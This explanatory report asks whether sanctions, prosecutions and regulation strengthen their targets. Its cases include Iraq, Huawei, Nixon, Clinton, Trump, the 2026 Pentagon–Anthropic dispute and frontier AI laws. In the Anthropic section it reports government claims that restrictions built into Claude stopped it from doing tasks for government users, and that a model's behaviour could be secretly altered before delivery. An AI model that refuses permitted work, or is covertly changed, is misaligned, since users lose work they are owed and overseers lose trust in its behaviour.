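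Some scholars think Iraq's government made the shortages worse on purpose by cutting public services and stopping people from running businesses. A ruler might do this because people who can get food from private traders depend less on the state.

Saddam stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003, and Seitz and Zazzaro note a view that the backlash against the sanctions helped him more than the sanctions hurt him. But they also report that Iraq lost between $175 billion and $250 billion in oil revenue, which he could have spent on weapons and patronage. He had also lost control of much of the Kurdish north by the end of 1991. He probably gained control over what ordinary Iraqis ate, but he had run a brutal police state for years before the sanctions and might have kept power without the rations.

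### When targeted sanctions miss their target

After Iraq, many governments turned to targeted sanctions, which aim to hurt a country's leaders and their allies without harming everyone else. *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis, 2019) models why these may also fail. A ruler who cares more about the elite than the rest of the population can respond by taxing the population and giving the money to the elite.

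In a simple version of the model, two groups, the elite and everyone else, each start with 100, and the ruler gives the elite's welfare twice as much weight as everyone else's. If he can move money freely, he gives the elite two-thirds of the total, so they have 133 and everyone else has 67. Sanctions then take 30 from the elite. The ruler divides the remaining 170 in the same proportions, leaving the elite with 113 and everyone else with 57. The elite lose 20, and everyone else loses 10, even though the sanctions were meant to spare them. If the ruler could not move money between the groups, the elite would bear the whole loss of 30.

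In this model, sanctions leave even a ruler who can move money freely worse off than before. The model therefore explains how sanctions can fail, but for them to backfire there must be another effect, such as the fall in supporters' alternatives in the earlier example.

North Korea shows how much it matters whether people can earn a living without the state. Peksen cites it as a regime that kept senior officials and officers united with luxury goods, better salaries and subsidies, while Davis cites it as one that struggled to protect them. From November 2016 new sanctions hit exports such as coal and seafood, which paid for the elite's privileges. Many ordinary North Koreans earned their living in informal markets that the state found hard to tax. Davis quotes a Japanese journalist who said that the sanctions hit hardest the 20 to 30 per cent of people who still relied on state wages and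 rations, and that a successful market trader could earn as much in a day as many officers earned in a month.

Both accounts can be right, since a regime can lose income and still keep its supporters together. But in North Korea, the people who depended on the state suffered most, while traders could get by without it. Shortages are more likely to strengthen a ruler when the state is the only supplier most people can afford, as in Iraq.

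### Sanctioned firms and state help

Firms can also become more dependent on the state. An oil company that borrows $60 million from foreign banks and $40 million from state banks loses the foreign loans when sanctions begin. If the government values the company, it may tell the state banks to raise their lending to $110 million. The company can then borrow more than before, but the government can bankrupt it by calling in the loans. The sanctions have therefore given the ruler more power over the company's managers, even if the company has grown.

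The evidence on Russian firms is mixed. Peeva cites research showing that targeted sanctions hurt firms with ties to political and business elites in Russia and Iran. But some of the sanctioned firms in her data added staff. Government contracts or loans could explain that growth, as could ordinary demand for what the firms sold. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how much government help each firm received and how much it would have grown without sanctions.

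In May 2019 the United States barred American companies from supplying Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Huawei lost access to the most advanced chips and sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Its revenue fell from about 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 862 billion by 2024.

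Huawei's recovery shows that it survived the restrictions, but not that they made it stronger. Its revenue grew by about 19 per cent in 2019. If it had grown by just 5 per cent a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,080 billion yuan in 2024, a quarter more than its actual revenue that year.

The argument that sanctions backfire is stronger for AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These rules limit what Nvidia, the market leader, can sell there, and so protect Huawei, which also designs AI chips, from competition. But the restrictions on chip manufacturing also limit how many chips Huawei can obtain.

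Suppose Huawei would sell 30 AI chips a year in open competition with Nvidia. If restrictions remove Nvidia from the market and Huawei can obtain 50 chips, it can sell them all and gain 20 sales. If it can obtain only 20, it loses 10 sales, however many Chinese customers want its chips. The dispute is therefore largely about how many good chips China's factories can make. It is also about how much of their progress American restrictions caused, because the Chinese government was already spending heavily before 2019 to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

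### What would settle the question

To measure the rally effect, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after sanctions begin, and to find a similar country that did the same thing but wasn't sanctioned. Countries spared by a veto at the United Nations Security Council might serve as comparisons, although countries with powerful allies differ from those without them. Researchers could also track sanctioned rulers with the yearly scores of personal power that Timoneda and colleagues used for coups. Those scores would show whether rulers gained control over appointments and the armed forces, which opinion surveys can't measure.

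For Huawei, the most useful figures would be the number of AI chips it can obtain each year, its prices, and the share of its sales that depends on government orders or subsidies. Researchers could compare these with forecasts made before May 2019, and with the same figures for other Chinese chip designers that gained from Nvidia's absence but could still use foreign factories.

Researchers could also learn from what happens when sanctions end. If a ruler's extra power came from controlling scarce goods, it should shrink once people can buy those goods elsewhere. Similarly, if Huawei's gains in AI chips came only from protection from competition, it should lose customers when Nvidia can sell its best chips in China again. If its customers stay because its chips have become good enough, the restrictions will have helped create a lasting competitor.

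## Does legal or official attack win its target public sympathy?

A ruler under sanctions can tell citizens that foreigners are attacking their country, which may lead them to rally behind the ruler. A politician prosecuted at home or a company blacklisted by its own government has no foreign enemy to blame. To win sympathy, they have to convince people that the attack is unfair.

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, argues that an attack turns the public against the attacker if people see it as unjust and word of it reaches people who care. But most injustices by powerful groups don't backfire, he writes in an outline for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), because the attackers find ways to reduce the outrage. He lists five such methods, and Commons Library, a website for campaigners, pairs each with a response.

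| What attackers do | How targets and their supporters can respond |
|---|---|
| Cover up the action | Expose it |
| Devalue the target | Show the target's worth |
| Reinterpret what happened, by lying, minimising, blaming or framing | Keep stressing the injustice |
| Use official channels to give an appearance of justice | Mobilise support and be wary of official channels |
| Intimidate or reward people involved | Stand up to intimidation and bribery |

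Martin mainly asks whether an attack harms the attacker, and that can happen without the target gaining power. In 1960 South African police shot and killed perhaps a hundred peaceful protesters at Sharpeville. The massacre badly damaged the government's reputation abroad, but within weeks the government banned the main black opposition organisations. The target's side can gain in the long run. *When repression backfires* argues that the 1991 massacre of protesters by Indonesian troops in Dili, East Timor, began a process that led to independence.

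Martin developed the theory for attacks on weaker people. Reis and Martin's *Psychological dynamics of outrage against injustice* describes a struggle between "powerful perpetrators and challengers". A president or a large company can publicise an attack far more easily than a protester can, but has more trouble looking like a victim. But Martin's *Theory and backfire* includes the demonisation of Saddam Hussein among its examples, so the theory can cover a powerful target whose attacker is even stronger. Powerful people can also claim sympathy if their opponents seem to be bending the rules to attack them.

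### Nixon and Clinton

Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton both faced impeachment, in which the House of Representatives charges a president and the Senate holds the trial. Supporters of each said that his opponents were trying to undo an election. The public accepted this argument far more readily from Clinton's supporters.

| | Nixon | Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Approval early in the scandal (Gallup) | 67%, January 1973 | 60%, January 1998 |
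| Approval at the height of the crisis (Gallup) | 24%, August 1974 | 73%, December 1998 |
| Own party's votes to impeach | 6 of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee | 5 Democrats in the full House |
| Outcome | Resigned | Acquitted by the Senate |

In the Watergate scandal the president was the attacker rather than the target, and his attack backfired in the way Martin describes. Nixon had helped to conceal his campaign's link to a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex. In October 1973 he had the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, dismissed for demanding recordings of his conversations. The attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order, protests poured into Washington, and within days Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings.

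In August 1974 a newly released recording showed Nixon trying to stop the FBI's investigation. The Republicans who had voted against impeachment in committee then said they would support it. About half of Republican voters still approved of him, but he needed the votes of 34 senators to avoid removal, and senior Republicans told him he had far fewer. He announced his resignation the next day.

The House accused Clinton of lying under oath and obstructing justice to hide an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. His approval rating rose from 63 to 73 per cent in the days around the vote to impeach him. Many Americans believed he had lied but thought removal too harsh a penalty. However, Clinton had also bombed Iraq that week, which may have rallied the public behind him, and his rating was back in the sixties within about three weeks. The economy was also booming, whereas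 Nixon had presided over an oil shortage and rapid inflation.

No Democratic senator voted to convict the president. Party loyalty probably mattered as well as his popularity, but the two are hard to separate. His 60 per cent approval gave Democrats less reason to abandon him, and their defence of him gave voters less reason to do so.

Clinton probably did not gain power from impeachment. His party gained five House seats in the November 1998 midterms, which is unusual for a president's party, and the Republican speaker, Newt Gingrich, gave up his post. But Republicans kept control of both chambers, and Clinton could not run again. Impeachment seems to have hurt his opponents more than it helped him.

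### Donald Trump's indictments

Prosecutors indicted Donald Trump four times between March and August 2023, while he was seeking the Republican nomination for president. The charges concerned business records in New York, classified documents, and his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. In FiveThirtyEight's polling average, his support among Republican primary voters rose from about 45 per cent before the first indictment to about 50 per cent a few weeks later, but hardly moved after the other three.

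That pattern fits a burst of sympathy after the first indictment. But Trump's main rival, Ron DeSantis, had been losing ground since the winter, so some of these voters might have moved to Trump anyway. Trump's primary gains also came mostly from Republicans switching candidates, which added little to his support in a general election.

Many Republicans told pollsters that the charges made them more likely to support Trump. But the political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock had shown in survey experiments published in 2021 that such answers are unreliable, because people often report their current attitude when asked how it has changed. If 60 voters who have backed Trump for years say that an indictment makes them "more likely" to support him, he may have gained no votes. Graham and Coppock got more accurate answers by asking people what they would have thought if they had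 not heard the news.

Donations are harder to dismiss as evidence of sympathy because supporters gave their own money. Trump's campaign said it raised more than $4 million in the day after his first indictment, over a quarter of it from first-time donors. After a New York jury convicted him in May 2024, the campaign reported raising nearly $53 million in a day. Some donors may just have given earlier than planned. His political committees also spent roughly $50 million on legal costs in 2023, which used up a lot of the money that sympathy brought in.

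In the wider electorate, the best before-and-after evidence weakly suggests that the conviction hurt Trump. When The New York Times re-interviewed almost 2,000 voters after the conviction, his lead over Joe Biden among them had shrunk from three points to one. The same people answered both times, so a different sample can't explain the change, but other news in the meantime could. Trump won the election that November, but so much else happened in the campaign that his victory doesn't show whether the prosecutions helped him.

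Trump's clearest gain in power was a July 2024 Supreme Court ruling that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The court made the ruling in an appeal against one of the federal prosecutions, and would have had no occasion to make it if that prosecution hadn't been brought. The ruling is entrenchment in the strict sense, because it makes any later prosecution of a president harder, and it doesn't depend on public sympathy for Trump.

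### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government turned against Anthropic, the frontier AI developer that makes the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

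In late 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

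Hegseth argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, a senior official, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to ask for exceptions. WFMD reported that the department's spokesman also denied any interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement.

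The department also doubted that Claude would work when needed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department uncertain about what it would do. Government lawyers added that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

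Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can do. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down once the department has installed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

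Both sides could therefore say they were resisting a more powerful party. Hegseth described the dispute as a technology company dictating to the armed forces, and Anthropic described it as a government punishing a supplier for refusing a contract term.

### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and Lin found this hard to reconcile with a belief that it was a saboteur. On 4 March, just after the designation, Michael had also written to Amodei that a new contract was "very close". Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

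On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on the designation under the other law. That law covers risks from "any person", while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary". Katsas concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

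On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

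### What Anthropic gained and lost

| Measure | What happened | Effect on Anthropic's power |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | The department cancelled its contracts and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor | Loss |
| Other federal agencies | Agencies cut ties in February, and a court blocked the ban in March | Temporary loss, with some lasting doubt |
| Business customers | More than 100 raised concerns, and at least one partner moved a contract to a rival's model | Loss of unknown size |
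| Consumers | Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States | Gain of unknown duration |
| Staff at rival companies | Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic | More support, little direct power |
| Influence on military use of AI | OpenAI signed a deal to replace Claude in classified systems | Loss |

Claude ranked 131st on Apple's American App Store at the end of January and rose from sixth to first in the last week of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). But 9to5Mac noted that it had already entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign. The designation therefore explains at most the last few places of the climb, although those places can represent many downloads.

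Some of Claude's new users were probably reacting against OpenAI rather than to the attack on Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026), and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If OpenAI had turned the deal down, Claude might have gained far fewer users from the same designation.

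The financial losses are uncertain too. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence before Lin was the company's forecast that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Lin's injunction of 26 March prevented much of that. The September ruling may have revived the risk, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

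To make up for losses on that scale, Anthropic would need about 4.2 million extra subscribers, each paying $20 a month for a full year, for every $1 billion lost. The company said its paid subscriptions had more than doubled in the first two months of 2026, but some of that growth came before the dispute.

Anthropic drew broad support, including from people in the industry. Former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups and trade associations all filed briefs for the company in the Washington case, while the government had one outside brief, from Thayer. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity and could not stop their employers from selling to the Pentagon. A threat to resign would have put more pressure on the companies.

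Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the designation. Lin replied that the rise did not show the measures were harmless, because the injunction had restored the earlier state of affairs. The rise also does not show that public sympathy made the company stronger. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. An agency that needs the best available model may keep dealing with a company whatever the public thinks of it.

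Officials in the administration disagreed about how to treat Anthropic. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). So far, Anthropic has gained popularity but lost power over the issue in dispute, how the armed forces may use its models. The attempt to constrain it will look much more like a backfire if it regains its defence contracts on its own terms.

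### When sympathy turns into power

People seem most likely to sympathise with a powerful target when the penalty looks out of proportion to the offence. Many Americans thought Clinton's impeachment was disproportionate, while each new piece of evidence made Nixon's removal look more deserved. The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, but Hegseth also barred contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, which made it easier to see the company as a victim. The administration also made the dispute hard to keep quiet by announcing its measures on social media, in language that Lin quoted against it.

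Sympathy also depends on existing loyalty. Trump's supporters already distrusted the prosecutors and took an indictment as confirmation. Other voters had less reason to see the charges as persecution, which may explain why he gained support in the primary but, on the available evidence, not in the wider electorate.

Sympathy gives the target power only if the sympathisers control something the target needs. Republican primary voters could give Trump the nomination, but the voters who still approved of Nixon in August 1974 had no vote in the Senate. Claude's new users can bring Anthropic revenue but can't award it defence contracts. Downloading an app or signing a petition, as supporters of Nvidia's Jensen Huang did in November 2026, also requires little of people, so it is a poor guide to what they would do if support required much more.

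Anthropic could show how long the sympathy lasted by reporting how many of the people who installed Claude between 28 February and 3 March still used it six months later, compared with those who joined after the Super Bowl advertisements. Researchers could find out what moved people by telling randomly chosen groups about the designation, the OpenAI deal or both, and then offering each group a paid subscription. Contractors' spending on Claude and rival models, before and after the March injunction and the September ruling, would show how much business Anthropic lost because of the designation. The best evidence on prosecutions, as on sanctions, would come from interviewing the same people before and after.

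## Does regulation leave the largest firms stronger?

The Pentagon's measures singled out Anthropic, but most regulation applies to every firm in an industry. A rule can therefore cost the largest firms money and still strengthen them if it hurts their rivals more.

### How a rule can help the firms it constrains

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A firm needs someone to read the rule and write the required reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If that costs $1 million a year, it takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a firm with $10 million in revenue and 0.01 per cent for a firm with $10 billion. If both firms normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the rule takes all of the small firm's profit and 0.1 per cent of the large firm's.

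The large firm still loses the $1 million it spends on compliance unless it wins business from rivals that close. If five of these small firms close and all their customers move to the large firm, its revenue rises by $50 million and its profit, before that cost, by $5 million. A cost that rises in line with sales, such as a tax on each unit, gives it no such advantage.

A settlement can also protect a dominant firm. A court might break up a company that loses a monopoly lawsuit. Settling removes that risk in exchange for some concessions, and the company can later cite the government's agreement when somebody challenges its position. If the settlement pays the government out of the company's future sales, the government also has a reason to want those sales to continue.

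Large firms can influence the rules too. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each a year, and five firms split the money equally. Each firm gains $20 million a year, so it can profitably spend several million on lobbying, but no customer would spend more than a dollar a year to stop the rule. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public.

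A standard example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states. In 40 years it never approved a new major long-distance airline, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). But incumbents don't always win. Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. The railways wanted low limits, but the limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had many trucks. Capture can also end, as it did when Congress opened airline routes to competition in 1978.

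### Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits what firms may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a firm's global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured what happened to the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. It used 14 scans of more than 27,000 popular websites, made between late May and early December 2018 through a connection that looked like a visitor in France. Each scan recorded which vendors each site contacted.

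A week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of 15 per cent. Sites mostly kept their largest vendors. Google lost about 6 per cent of its links to websites, while all other vendors together lost about 19 per cent of theirs, so Google's share of links rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with an index that squares each vendor's percentage share and adds the results. Two equal firms would score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and ten would score 1,000. The index for all vendors rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, and the index for advertising vendors rose 25 per cent. With Google and Facebook left out, it fell 6 per cent.

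Most of this effect disappeared within months. By the end of 2018 the average site used as many vendors as before, and overall concentration was only 0.6 per cent above its starting level, though concentration in advertising was still 6.3 per cent higher. The later figures are less reliable because the law also affected sites outside Europe, leaving no clean comparison group. European regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites that had dropped vendors out of caution may have brought them back when no fines came.

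Whether the law backfired depends on the measure. Google and Facebook gained market share, but the market shrank. The proportion of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent in the first week.

The study also suggests that rules can favour large firms by influencing their customers' choices, largely regardless of the firms' own compliance costs. Websites decided which vendors to keep, and they may have thought that a large vendor offered a better product or less legal risk. Concentration rose by similar amounts whether or not a site used a tool for asking visitors' consent, so the websites' choices seem to have mattered more than the visitors'. If websites avoid small vendors because of perceived legal risk, exempting those vendors from the paperwork won't bring the websites back.

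### Standard Oil, AT&T and the cigarette makers

In May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, owned about a quarter of the shares and received the same fraction of each new company. His biographer Ron Chernow puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. But cars were greatly increasing demand for petrol, which would have raised the value of an undivided Standard Oil too. Investors also learned more about what the separate businesses were worth, so some of Rockefeller's gain was probably value he already owned that the old share price hadn't reflected.

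Rockefeller had stopped running Standard Oil years before the break-up, so his new wealth gave him no new control over the oil industry. At first the same shareholders owned all 34 companies, which competed little, but no single management could direct them any longer. The break-up eventually ended one company's command of the industry, so it looks like a backfire only if its purpose was to make Rockefeller poorer.

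AT&T's settlement two years later is a better candidate. The telephone company had been buying its competitors, and the Justice Department was threatening to sue. In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised that the company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without approval. The government accepted this promise, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, and left the rest of AT&T intact. In 1921 Congress exempted approved telephone mergers from competition law.

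AT&T's share of American telephones rose from about half in 1907 to nearly 60 per cent in 1912 and nearly 80 per cent by the early 1930s. The share was therefore growing at least as fast before the commitment as after it, and AT&T might have reached 80 per cent sooner if it had been free to buy any competitor. The stronger argument that the commitment backfired is that it removed the threat of a break-up. The government did not bring another major competition case against AT&T until 1949.

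The settlement that cigarette makers reached with state governments in November 1998 gave the states a direct interest in the companies' sales. Forty-six states had claimed the cost of treating sick smokers from the four largest manufacturers, which together sold more than 95 per cent of American cigarettes. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. Because the payments varied with the number of cigarettes sold, they worked much like a tax, and the companies passed them on to smokers. The largest manufacturers immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack.

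A newcomer outside the settlement could have undercut them by about that amount, so the states passed laws that made such firms pay a similar sum per cigarette into an escrow account. The laws protected the four companies as well as the states' income, but not completely, and firms outside the settlement had about 8 per cent of the market by 2003. The four companies gained safety from the states' lawsuits and some protection from cheaper rivals, but their market share shrank, and cigarette sales fell by about a fifth between 1998 and 2005.

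The 1984 break-up of AT&T shows that a constraint on a dominant firm can last. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and in 1982 the firm agreed to give up its local telephone companies. It lost about three-quarters of its assets when those companies separated on 1 January 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. In 2005 one of the former local companies bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

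In 1913 AT&T promised to behave well but kept the local lines that its competitors needed. After 1984 other companies owned those lines and had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, so AT&T could no longer use the lines to hold back rivals such as MCI, which were already in business and ready to take its customers.

### Who says that AI rules would entrench the leaders?

OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS. Critics suspected that OpenAI, already at the frontier, wanted to make it harder for others to catch up. Since then, critics have mostly directed this accusation at Anthropic.

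In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). After leaving the post, he said that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, but that rules would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). His argument therefore doesn't depend on bad faith, because rules sought out of sincere concern for safety could also keep out new competitors.

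Venture capitalists like Sacks make money by investing in young companies, while Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept out new competitors. These interests are a good reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show who is right.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August 2026 that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Amodei pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing.

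Kahn sides with Amodei and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though chains probably find its rules easier to follow than small owners do. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because customers would notice if regulation stopped one of six companies from training frontier models, while diners would still have plenty of choice if it closed 100 of 3,000 restaurants.

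Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, dispute the idea that competition thrives when governments stay out. They argue that the United States never regulated the problems that arose in search, app stores, cloud computing and social media, and that those markets became highly concentrated. AI developers now depend on them. If the AI market would become concentrated without regulation, a rule backfires only if it makes the market even more concentrated. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

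Sacks's argument is strongest against licensing, where a developer cannot release a model until an agency approves it. He warned of long queues for approval. A start-up with enough cash for twelve months would spend half of it during a six-month wait, while an established company could keep selling its existing models. By contrast, a requirement to publish a report costs money but doesn't stop anyone from selling.

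### What the laws ask of smaller developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not require a licence of this kind. All three base who has duties on the amount of computation used to train a model, and the two state laws also use revenue.

| Law | Heaviest duties | Who has them | What smaller developers owe | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports, if they train above 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
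| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | The same | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Developers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Technical documents and a copyright policy, from 10²³ | Applies to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

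Amodei's reply is therefore mostly right about the state laws, but low revenue doesn't exempt a company from every duty. SB 53 requires transparency reports from all frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). RAISE does the same, and also requires them all to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A start-up with revenue of $10 million would have these duties if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

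Few start-ups could afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above that threshold only if the computing cost at least $100 million. Even if compliance cost $1 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run. New York's Act, according to the text published by the State Senate, also charges large developers alone for the cost of running the scheme.

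The claim is stronger in Europe. The same bill put the cost of adapting a model with 10²⁵ operations at $10 million. If training a model of that size costs about the same, $1 million of compliance adds 10 per cent. The European threshold also makes no exception for low revenue. CSIS found that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and only three above 10²⁶, from xAI and OpenAI. The count of three is almost certainly too low, since it includes no models from Anthropic or Google.

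Fixed thresholds will also catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years and $6.25 million in eight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) records a similar criticism of SB 1047, that a threshold nobody could adapt might eventually cover routine development. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

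The revenue test could also classify a small company with a rich owner as large, because it counts the revenue of affiliates. The law firm Steptoe warns that affiliates could include major investors. But SB 53 defines an affiliate by control (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), so a start-up would not normally count as large just because a large technology company holds a minority stake.

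### Did the leading companies shape the rules?

The history of these laws gives some support to Stigler's theory, though not in the way Sacks describes. CSIS reports that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Early versions of RAISE required outside evaluations of models, but legislators removed this requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

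New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

If leading companies helped to weaken these laws, they escaped a constraint but did not hinder start-ups. That makes the laws weak, but it isn't a backfire. A law can still favour some companies if it copies what they already do. When a law requires developers to publish a safety framework, those that already publish one have little extra to do, while competitors without one must write it from scratch. But the state laws apply this requirement only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the advantage is over other large companies.

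Illinois's new law, SB 315, will test whether stricter rules have a different effect. It requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the three states that have enacted laws on frontier AI.

The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that these laws entrench the largest firms, but there has been little time to measure their effects. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and RAISE has not yet taken effect. The GDPR study is one reason to keep checking. Size thresholds can exempt smaller suppliers from the law, but a bank buying an AI system may still prefer a supplier with a published safety framework and a large legal department.

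### How to find out

Economists often study a rule by comparing firms just above its threshold with firms just below. Too few companies train models this large for this method to work well here. The state laws also apply to developers based elsewhere, so comparing California with a state that has no such law wouldn't help much either.

The gap between the American and European thresholds allows a better test. A developer whose largest model used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations has the full set of European duties but none under SB 53 or RAISE. Researchers could compare when such developers release models in Europe and in the United States, before and after August 2025. If small developers begin to delay or skip European releases while the leaders don't, and the leaders' share of sales grows faster in Europe than in America, the evidence will support Sacks's argument. If release dates and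 sales shares change in the same way in both places, the duties probably have little effect.

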